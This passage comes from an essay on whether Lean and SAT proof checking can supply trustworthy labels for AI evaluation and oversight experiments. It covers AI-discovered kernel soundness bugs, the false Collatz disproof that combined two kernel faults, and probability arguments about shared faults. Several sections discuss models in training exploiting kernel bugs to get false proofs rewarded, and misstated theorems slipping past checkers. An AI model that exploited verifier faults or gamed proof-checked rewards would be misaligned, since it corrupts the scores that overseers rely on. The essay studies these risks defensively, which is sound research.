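| Compiling every module | No errors |
| Listing the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Comparing the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| Replaying every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| nanoda on the full export | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Newest con-leche on the full export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
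| con-leche's comparison of the statements with the challenge | All five matched |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted, after a higher step limit for five modules |
| con-leche and con-ron as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | No verdict |
| Lean's kernel on the export, and the full Comparator run | Still running |

The older copies of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they did not support one of the types in the proof. Sutherland records this as "not a rejection". An automated pipeline should also record it separately from a rejected proof.

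Very large proofs are becoming hard to check, though few proofs used as labels will be that large. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard describes how Anthropic asked for his opinion on its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine quickly ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and concedes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to that size. The developers are working on a more compact export format and on checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

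### Are stored proof terms worth keeping?

Some proof assistants don't need to store proofs. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that a proof assistant could protect its theorems with an abstract type, whose values only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create. Each kernel function carries out one rule of inference. One function, for instance, takes the theorems "*P* implies *Q*" and "*P*" and returns the theorem "*Q*". The rest of the program can call these functions in any order but has no other way to make a theorem. Anything of type "theorem" must therefore have come from the rules, so the program doesn't need to record the steps. The proof assistants HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle use this method, called the LCF approach after Milner's system.

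Lawrence Paulson, who helped develop Isabelle, defended this design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He thought storing proofs used a lot of memory for little benefit, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Paulson also objects to what Lean puts in its kernel. The kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which define objects by listing the ways to construct them. For example, zero is a natural number, and so is the successor of any natural number. The rules become complicated when one such definition is nested inside another, and the bug behind the false Collatz disproof was in the code that handles this nesting. In set theory or in the simpler logic of the HOL systems, developers can construct these types from a few basic principles. The work is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel,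 so a mistake in it cannot lead to a contradiction. On this view, the systems that store proofs are less safe because they have large kernels.

De Moura defends proof terms as a protection against attackers. Somebody who wants a false theorem accepted can bypass the restrictions Lean places on its own language by writing compiled files directly or modifying the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to check the finished proof by itself, in a separate process, which requires the proof to exist as data. Stored terms also let other people write kernels in other languages. De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the Collatz case, because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and nanoda caught several other mistakes that a later search found in the official kernel.

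The number of known bugs is a poor way to decide between them, because it depends on how many people, and now how many AI systems, have looked for bugs in each program. Lean has recently been searched far more than most. How much logic the kernel should contain is also a separate question from whether to keep the proof, since a system could have few rules and still store its proofs.

In the summer of 2026 Breitner tried something close to this combination for Lean by having Claude modify nanoda so that it justified each step inside a small LCF-style system for set theory. The program handled a sizable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. The work also produced a tool that builds Lean's inductive types, including nested ones, from a few basic types and proves that they obey the expected rules. This gives some support to Paulson's view that the kernel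 need not contain all that machinery. Breitner, however, thinks the theory of nested types was always plausible and that the danger lay in the complicated code.

For labels, the stored proof seems to me the more important of the two, because the person who needs the label is usually not the one who produced the proof. An LCF system can check someone else's proof by rerunning the proof script, but the script is a program that runs alongside the kernel, and only the programming language protects the kernel from it. The experimenter can archive an exported proof term, send it to a colleague, and check it years later with a kernel that did not exist when the model wrote the proof.

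### Is a Lean check an appeal to authority?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, responded in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". A mathematician is supposed to doubt a claim until the argument compels belief, and Friedman does not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true before studying them personally. In Friedman's account, Lean mechanizes part of the skeptic's job, but a certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for working through the doubts oneself.

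Nobody has to take the authority's word. Sutherland published the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis with digital fingerprints of the files and the commands for checking them. A skeptic whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on it in a few minutes. Skeptics who don't trust con-leche can choose another checker, since Breitner counts 36 in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena, or write their own. An ordinary appeal to authority offers no such option, because asking a famous mathematician a second time whether a theorem is true produces the same testimony.

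This answers only part of the objection. Most people will never run the check, and those who do still rely on programs and hardware they have not examined. Running a kernel also doesn't give anyone the understanding that Friedman wants from a proof. That is a loss for mathematics, but a label only has to be correct. An experimenter can score a model on theorems beyond human reach without understanding the proofs, as long as people who distrust the score can recheck the proofs with tools they choose themselves.

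## Errors found in proof assistants and the defences against them

Rechecking a proof with another kernel helps only if the kernels are right, and kernels have bugs like any other program. In Machine Logic, Paulson declined to gloat about the Collatz bug. Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, and for all he knew, somebody would find "a new and monstrous bug" the next day. In 2026 people began searching for such bugs with AI models and found more than a dozen across four kernels.

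### What a proof of False allows

In Lean, False is a proposition that has no proof. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to construct its members, and for False the list is empty. The list also determines how to reason from the proposition. From "*A* or *B*", one can prove a statement *P* by proving it once in the case where *A* holds and once in the case where *B* holds. False has no cases to go through, so *P* follows at once, whatever *P* is:

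```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := False.elim h
```

This rule, which logicians call the principle of explosion, is harmless as long as nobody can supply *h*. But if a kernel accepts a proof of False, an author can apply the theorem above to that proof and prove any conjecture, or its negation, in one more line.

A hole in a proof assistant's kernel can produce a wrong label for any statement in the test, because anything can be proved from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Whoever exploits the hole can choose the label. Most faults in a label source affect only some cases. For example, a chess engine with a blind spot misjudges certain positions, and a buggy SAT solver gets certain formulas wrong.

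An experimenter can also test for faults by planting statements known to be false among the problems. False statements have no valid proof, so an accepted proof of one reveals a fault somewhere in the chain. The absence of such a proof is weaker evidence that the chain is sound, because a model might detect the planted statements and not submit proofs of them.

### The first searches

In March 2026 Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False. The search found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq), two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

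The official kernel's clean record lasted four months, until Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 on 22 July to fix a soundness bug. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel did not check for variables that were never introduced in the values of "opaque" definitions, which later proofs cannot look inside. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use this to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to do this. The bug did not affect Comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof.

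This fault may well have been there in March. When one searcher using one model finds nothing, there may still be faults that a better model would find, and the models were improving quickly.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that repeatedly changes a positive whole number, halving it if it is even and tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

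On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

De Moura traces the fault to the kernel's treatment of nested types, whose definitions mention the type itself inside another type, such as a list. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees. To check this definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to stand in for "list of family trees". Some types have a phantom parameter, an argument that appears in the type's name but nowhere in its contents. The kernel dropped these arguments when it generated the auxiliary type,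 so it never checked them. A malformed term in that position could lead it to accept a proof of False.

Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered this bug, because the elaborator checks the argument and reports an error. The false proof used a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes the file, to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the code and not in Lean's logic.

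nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped. But the week-old copy had an unrelated fault in its handling of projections, which are terms that take one component out of a structure. It did not verify which type a projection claimed to come from. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. In the position that the official kernel never inspected, Kumar's proof had an expression that the old nanoda would accept, so a single proof got past both.

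lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel, for a simpler reason. Its developers had ported this part of the code from the official kernel, and the missing check was missing in the copy too.

The timing is odd because the proof relied on a nanoda bug that had become public only days before. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner attributes the timing to the recent availability of models strong enough to find the fault in Lean. Either way, anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs should update nanoda as well as Lean, as Lean (2026) advised with version 4.32.2. The exploit worked through Comparator if the user relied only on the official kernel.

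### The bug hunt that followed

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six resulting fixes and reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes. The notes for version 4.33.0 from Lean (2026) classify three of the six as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as a fix for a possible one. Only one of the bugs could have affected a user of Comparator. Lean sorts its types into levels, with propositions at the bottom, and this bug meant that the kernel did not always detect when a complicated expression for a level could equal the bottom level.

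De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about a "soundness bug hunt". Version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), it closed three more ways to prove False, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models.

The first concerned how the kernel checks whether two terms are equal by definition. Its test never accepts a false equality but sometimes misses a true one. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had confirmed and chained them together. If it had confirmed that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal even where the direct test would have failed. The result of a check could therefore depend on which checks had run before it. A specially made input used this to get a rule for some type, where the rule's behavior did not match its description, and then used the rule to prove False.

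The second error was in how Lean's kernel separates proofs from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, which is safe only if nobody can store data in a proof and read it out again. Otherwise, one proof could hold 0 and another 1, and because the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel has a guard against this, but it skipped the guard, instead of rejecting the term, when it could not tell whether something was a proposition.

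The third fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for the kernel and every other Lean program. The runtime counts the references to each object and reclaims the object's memory when the count falls to zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially made input could push the count past its maximum, and the kernel could then read memory that the runtime had already reclaimed.

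The table lists the faults from July to September that could have let a stranger's false proof past the official kernel even after export.

| Fault | Fixed in | Other kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested type (the Collatz bug) | 4.32.2 | Current nanoda did not have it; lean4lean did |
| Unrecognized level of propositions | 4.33.0 | nanoda caught it |
| Equality test that depended on earlier questions | 4.34.0 | nanoda caught both known exploits |
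| Data taken out of a proof | 4.34.0 | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably did not have the fault |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | 4.34.0 | No effect on kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

Breitner's tool for building inductive types from simpler ones also caught both exploits of the equality fault.

The nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem from the security company Trail of Bits belongs to a different category. According to Ilunga, the company was trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6 when it found the underlying fault, which is in a function that cuts pieces out of text. If the requested piece is far beyond the end of the text, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The proof exploits this mismatch through compiled evaluation, so an experimenter who permits only the three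 standard axioms would have rejected it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and a fix for the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

### How much a second kernel adds

A June 2026 slide presentation by Lean (2026) rightly argues that having several kernels helps, because disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. But an experimenter records a label when the kernels agree, and they can agree on an error. A month after the presentation, two of them accepted a proof of False.

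Suppose that one kernel wrongly accepts a false proof with probability *p*, and another does so with probability *q*. The chance that both accept it is

*p* × (the chance that the second kernel accepts a false proof that the first has accepted).

Suppose one kernel accepts an invalid proof with probability *p* and a second kernel accepts it with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is *pq*, which is one in a million when *p* and *q* are each one in a thousand. If the kernels share faults, the chance can be much larger than *pq*, and for two copies of the same program it is *p*.

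lean4lean appears beside nanoda in the June presentation. But Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's own page, describes it as derived directly from the official kernel, likely to share some of its bugs and "not really an independent implementation". The Collatz episode bore this out.

Writing a kernel from scratch reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in another programming language, and it still accepted the proof that took data out of a proposition. Two programmers who implement the same complicated rules can easily miss the same unusual case. A current nanoda would have let through one of the five faults in the table. If a fifth of the false proofs that pass the official kernel also pass nanoda, the one in a million becomes one in 5,000. Five faults are far too few for a real estimate, and nobody knows how often a false proof would hit each one, but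 the record doesn't support multiplying the two probabilities.

The calculation also assumes that false proofs arrive at random, but a model in training can make many attempts and gets a reward for any that pass. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a false proof through, a million attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the chance per attempt is one in 5,000, the figure is 86% after 10,000 attempts.

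An author who deliberately searches for faults has an even better chance of getting a false proof accepted. The two kernel bugs behind the Collatz proof were unrelated, and so in one sense independent, but this didn't help because someone built a proof that used both. Such an author can succeed when both kernels have a fault the author can find at the same time and one proof can combine them. If each kernel has such a fault 10% of the time, and the faults come and go independently, both kernels have one about 1% of the time.

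That differs from a 1% error rate in the labels. In 99 experiments out of 100, this cause would produce no wrong labels. In the hundredth, a model with a working exploit could "prove" any false statement in the test, so all the labels would be suspect. Collecting more labels in the same experiment would not reduce this risk.

A second kernel is most useful when it shares neither code nor a runtime with the first and both are up to date. Rechecking stored proofs with later versions of the kernels also helps, because a proof's author can only combine faults that were known when the proof was written.

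### Kernels with proofs of their own

Another defence is to prove that a kernel has no such faults. In October 2026 de Moura announced that Lean now ships with con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean with a finished proof of consistency. Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Breitner.

The theorem states that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a full collection of definitions, axioms and theorems. A model interprets each type as a set and each proof as a member of the corresponding set. False corresponds to the empty set, so an environment with a model cannot contain a proof of False. The theorem covers every input, including ones an attacker has designed.

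Proofs of this kind would probably have exposed the Collatz bug. The proof of correctness for lean4lean is unfinished, and in August it did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura notes that anyone who tried to complete that part would have found the missing check, because the proof would have failed without it.

The guarantee for con-leche depends on several things:

- **The set theory is consistent.** Some assumption like this is unavoidable. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.
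- **The proof is right.** Lean's official kernel checked it, which is circular, since faults in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. The circle is less worrying than it sounds. Every known fault needed a deliberately constructed input, so an honest proof is unlikely to have used one by accident, and other kernels can recheck it.
- **The compiled program does what its source code says.** The proof does not cover Lean's compiler, its runtime, or the library it uses for very large numbers.

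The last of these has already caused trouble. In April 2026, an AI agent testing a verified compression library written in Lean found no memory faults in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime, according to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*. The overflowing counter was another runtime fault, and con-leche's proof would not have ruled it out. Version 4.34.0 also stopped supporting older copies of the large-number library, because their bugs could in rare cases lead Lean to unsound results.

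con-ron is meant to cover this gap. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. con-ron does not use Lean's compiler or runtime. It relies on the Rust compiler and on Aeneas having represented the Rust code faithfully. A compiler or runtime bug would now have to occur in both languages and affect the same proof, which de Moura considers very unlikely. That seems right, because the two sets of tools have little in common, although the kernels do share an algorithm and would also share any flaw in the theorem about it.

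The verified checker con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Keeping its proof current may be harder than making it fast. Arthur Adjedj is renovating the official kernel, and Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof each time. A change that introduces a soundness bug should then break the proof.

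### Is there anything left to game?

Some writers treat a proof checker as a source of reward that a model cannot exploit. M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, write that a sound kernel can judge reasoning "with zero Goodharting: a proof checker cannot be flattered". Goodharting means optimizing a measure so hard that it stops tracking its intended target. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, argue that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof.

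Both claims are true of a kernel without bugs. But a training run uses a particular version of a kernel, and for most of 2026 the current version of Lean's official kernel had at least one bug that a determined author could have exploited.

M and Karmakar generated short programs at random and had a verifier choose the best of *N* candidates. One verifier ran each program and compared its output with the right answers. The other was a simple statistical model that scored programs by their surface features. With one candidate, the chosen program scored 0.079 out of 1 under either verifier. With 2,048, the choices of the verifier that ran the programs reached 0.831. The statistical model's choices improved until about 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.104, even though the scores it gave them kept rising. In a separate test with language models as judges, a model instructed to persuade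 the judge to give higher scores failed, but picking the honest answers that the judge rated highest was enough to inflate the scores.

A kernel's faults are far rarer than those of a statistical model, so ordinary selection is much less likely to find them. All the faults in the table need a specially constructed input, and an almost-working exploit earns no reward to guide a model toward a working one. A model that makes honest mistakes will therefore almost never get a false proof accepted. The danger comes from models that can find a fault by reasoning about the kernel's code. In 2026 several could do this when asked, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for the equality fault. Nobody yet knows whether a model in training would try this unasked.

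Buzzard, in Xena, also rejects both the view that a paper with Lean code is "definitely correct" and the view that soundness bugs and cheating models leave Lean's verdict with little value. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A kernel reliably catches ordinary mistakes of this kind, and they seem to be much more common than exploits.

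In an oversight experiment, the experimenter could give the model fewer ways to exploit the kernel by rejecting any exported proof that defines new inductive types. This would have blocked the Collatz exploit, but it would also reject some valid proofs. The experimenter could also keep one kernel out of training and use it only for scoring. If the model has learned to exploit the training kernel, many of its proofs should fail on the held-out kernel. Fixing the kernel afterward is not enough, because the model will still have learned to look for bugs.

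### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof could deceive experts. The specialist betting on deception wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and appears to establish a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing the proof, and it must take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean, broadly understood, or a subtle misstatement of the theorem.

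The bettor who expects this to happen has worked in formal methods for about eight years and also works in cybersecurity. The bettor argues that AI companies have a financial motive to train models heavily on theorem proving, and will do so, because it is the best of the tasks on which a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and the bettor sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. Some of the faults that OpenAI reported may have been found because a model was already cheating, though there is no evidence for this suspicion. The bettor has also learned from security work that attackers find routes nobody had considered, such as Rowhammer, which exploits the physics of memory chips.

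The other bettor, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with much of this, including that more soundness bugs will turn up and that some model will exploit one. The two disagree about how long the result could survive inspection. An exploit has to look normal under every kind of inspection, and most are brittle. For example, Lean's elaborator rejects the malformed type from the Collatz proof when it is written out as ordinary source, and trying to inspect the type in Lean's interactive display causes an error. The commands that let an author tamper with Lean are also distinctive enough that a text search can often find them. Experts can also load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it safely.

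These are good reasons to expect experts to find a kernel exploit quickly once they suspect one. They are weaker for a short exploit hidden in a hundred million lines of code, which this bettor also worries about, and weaker still for misstatements, which the bettor admits to having analyzed least. A misstated theorem can have a valid proof. In December, Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, got a deliberately misstated Goldbach conjecture past all six kernels on Comparator's public website. If the first bettor wins, a misstatement seems the more likely cause.

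Either outcome of the bet will be weak evidence about unreviewed labels, because the bet concerns a famous claim that experts are reading with suspicion, while an experiment may use thousands of obscure theorems that nobody reads. But some of the experts' tests can be automated. A script can write every definition in an exported proof back out as ordinary Lean source and flag any proof with a definition that fails to compile. That test alone would have flagged the Collatz disproof.

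## Confirming that the certified statement is the intended one

As with the mistyped Sudoku clue, a sound checker can correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement.

In Xena, Buzzard shows how easily this happens with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. With the variables renamed, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ never equals *z*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include zero. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all 0 and *n* is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition because a false statement can be well formed. The kernel would reject any proof of it but accept a very short disproof, and an experimenter who relied on that disproof would record the theorem as false.

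An extra assumption can cause the opposite error. Lecture notes from a course in Hanoi, VIASM (2026), formalize the claim that every prime above 2 is odd, but add the assumption that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the formal statement covers no numbers and Lean proves it at once. The original claim is true, but with the same assumption Lean would also prove a formal version of the false claim that every prime above 2 is even.

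### Lean code that states a different theorem

Sometimes the formal statement is fine but is for a different result. Buzzard counts 290 papers with Lean code among OpenAI's 722 (40%, though the same post elsewhere gives about 45%). In around 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in its own right. An experimenter who matched each paper's title with the kernel's verdict would therefore wrongly record Lech's conjecture as certified. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were unfinished. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically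 compared the Lean statements with those in the paper, though Buzzard had no reason to expect problems.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines of definitions

A person who knows Lean can spot the mistake in the Fermat example by reading two lines. Other statements take far longer to read because they use concepts that Mathlib does not yet define. For example, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, was proposed for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, and it relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib when Buzzard wrote about it.

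The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. It consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification. The statement of the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

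According to Buzzard, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the classification would be false, and no proof of it should exist. This reasoning works less well for a definition that is too broad. If one of the "families" accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove. The reasoning also depends on mathematicians already believing the classification. For a problem beyond human reach, nobody knows whether a proof should exist, so finding one is much weaker evidence that the statement is right.

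Famous conjectures have an advantage because many people read their formal statements. In December 2025, Rute (2025) opened a discussion among Lean users, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, in which Elliot Glazer judged that people had thoroughly scrutinized the definition of the Riemann hypothesis. This scrutiny probably helped when a proof appeared a year later. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in it after the computer checks. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma from a preprint is much harder to deal with, because an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the written one. A large set of labels would consist mostly of such lemmas.

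### Is faithful translation impossible for a machine?

An experimenter with thousands of questions in ordinary mathematical English will want a model to translate them into formal statements. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no machine can do this reliably in general, and they describe the task as "harder than any computational problem".

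Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook whose author lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, each in a variable *n* and some other variables. For one of these polynomials, the author defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but *N* may not exist. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no smallest exception, so *r* is undefined and the remark has no faithful translation. A translator that always either gives a faithful translation or reports that none exists would therefore have to decide whether *N* exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide this for every polynomial, even with the help of an imaginary device that solves the halting problem (telling whether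 a given program ever stops).

The paper measures a problem's difficulty by how many nested limits a solution needs. The halting problem needs one, because we can run a program, answer "it never stops" for as long as it keeps running, and change the answer if it stops. The answer is eventually right, but we may never know that it has settled. Deciding whether *N* exists takes two limits. Definitions that alternate more often between "for all" and "there exists" take three, four or more, and no fixed number is enough for all of them. In the paper's slogan, "any computational problem" means any problem that can be solved with some finite number of limits.

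If a model tries translations until Lean accepts one, the accepted translation can still differ from the intended statement. For example, the polynomial *x* + *y* − *n* always has a zero at *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so *N* does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts it.

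The theorem rules out less than the slogan suggests. It applies to a translator that must give a verdict on every input, whereas an experimenter can leave doubtful questions out of the test. The method for judging translations in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes an "undecidable" verdict for sources that leave too much unspecified. Human translators can't settle every such case either, and the proof doesn't show how often such cases come up in ordinary mathematics.

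A translator can also put the missing assumption into the statement: "there is a smallest such *n*, and if *r* is 1 divided by that number plus 1, then ...". The translator doesn't need to know whether *N* exists, because the prover now has to show it. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that this changes the meaning, since the textbook's author assumed *N*'s existence and did not assert it. The change seems worth making for a label, because if *N* doesn't exist, a sound kernel will accept no proof of the new statement, while the version with the default value would have produced the label "true".

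The paper's evidence about current practice is more worrying than its theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced a machine translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations, which Hales lists among the year's milestones. Lean users who read the code found serious problems. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry folder contained only proofs of results already in Mathlib. These comments concern individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. But Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, mostly with other AI models, and those checks missed these problems.

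### The Navier–Stokes dispute

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, it published a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two, partly with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found steps that don't match.

Lemma 8.6 of the written paper concerns an equation whose solution can be less smooth than its input. It bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, because its proof sums a different series. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and the kernel has not checked the bound the paper states.

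The other example comes from an argument that two solutions must be the same. The written proof bounds a pressure term using a single measure of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean proof also uses a measure of how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and it derives its bound from different inequalities. Neither bound can easily be converted into the other.

The main theorem is still proved despite these mismatches, because the kernel confirms that the formal proof's lemmas are strong enough for its later steps. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, quotes Hansen as calling the written proof neither wrong nor correct. The headline is misleading because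 nobody has shown an error in either proof. Reed reports no response from OpenAI. The company's code repository is described as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which could mean that every lemma matches or only that the main results do.

The dispute matters only for some labels. If the label is "this theorem is true", only the formal statement has to match the question, and the proof can take any route. If the label is "this written proof is correct", an accepted Lean proof is poor evidence. In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the right factors and produced a valid proof.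 An experimenter testing whether models can spot flawed arguments would have labelled this one correct if they had relied on the Lean proof.

Labels for written proofs need a translation that follows the argument step by step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which appeared before the dispute, does this for Euclidean geometry. Its system, PISTIS, divides the written proof into segments and formalizes them in order, so a gap in the argument shows up at a particular place and the prover does not silently work around it. This is encouraging, but the proofs in Euclid's *Elements* are short and orderly compared with those in a modern paper on fluid equations.

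### Errors in encoding a problem for a SAT solver

SAT solvers have the same problem. The original question has to be turned into a formula, usually by a short program called the encoder, and a bug in the encoder can make every label wrong in the same way.

Suppose we want to know whether three guests can each have their own chair if there are three chairs. The answer is yes. For each guest, the encoder should write the clause "this guest has chair 1, chair 2, or chair 3". If its loop stops one chair too early, these clauses omit chair 3, and the formula describes three guests on two chairs. The solver correctly reports "unsatisfiable" and a verified checker correctly accepts the proof, so the experimenter records the wrong answer, "no", to the original question.

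Now suppose that the encoder writes those clauses correctly but omits the rule against sharing chair 3. The solver may then seat two guests there and report "satisfiable". This mistake is easier to catch, because we can translate the assignment back into a seating plan and check the plan against the original rules without using the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer gives us no plan to check, so we have to rely on the encoder having written the rules correctly.

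The remedy is to prove that the encoding is right. For a "no" label, the proof has to show that any solution of the original problem would give an assignment that satisfies the formula, so if there is no such assignment, there is no solution. The converse isn't needed, so the formula may allow assignments that don't correspond to any solution.

For example, Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver on the empty hexagon problem. They showed that among any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The points can lie in infinitely many positions, so the solver's formula cannot list them. Instead, it has a variable for each group of three points, which records whether a path through them from left to right turns left or right. These turns determine which hexagons are convex and empty. The solver took about 17,300 hours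 of processor time to show that no combination of turns avoids an empty hexagon.

A reader still had to trust that the formula captured the geometry. In 2024 Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues used Lean to prove that if the formula is unsatisfiable, the theorem about points follows. Readers therefore no longer have to trust the encoding argument. They still have to read the Lean definition of an empty convex hexagon, which is much shorter than that argument, and check that the solver received the same formula that the Lean theorem is about.

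Proving a new encoding correct can be a research project, but verified encodings of common parts can be reused. Cayden Codel, Jeremy Avigad and Heule published a Lean library in 2023 with verified encodings for constraints such as "at most one of these" and "an odd number of these", and combined these to encode a Sudoku board. If the test problems are themselves formulas, they need no encoding, and the checked answer is for exactly the question the model received.

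The same approach works for Lean. As Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Compilation*, benchmarks for theorem proving use fixed formal statements, whereas a translator must produce the statement. If the experimenter shows the model the formal statement and asks whether it is true, the label is sure to apply to the question asked. But a misstatement can still spoil the test by making a problem far too easy. For example, the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would be correctly labeled "false", but a student could work that out.

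### Auditing the statements in a label set

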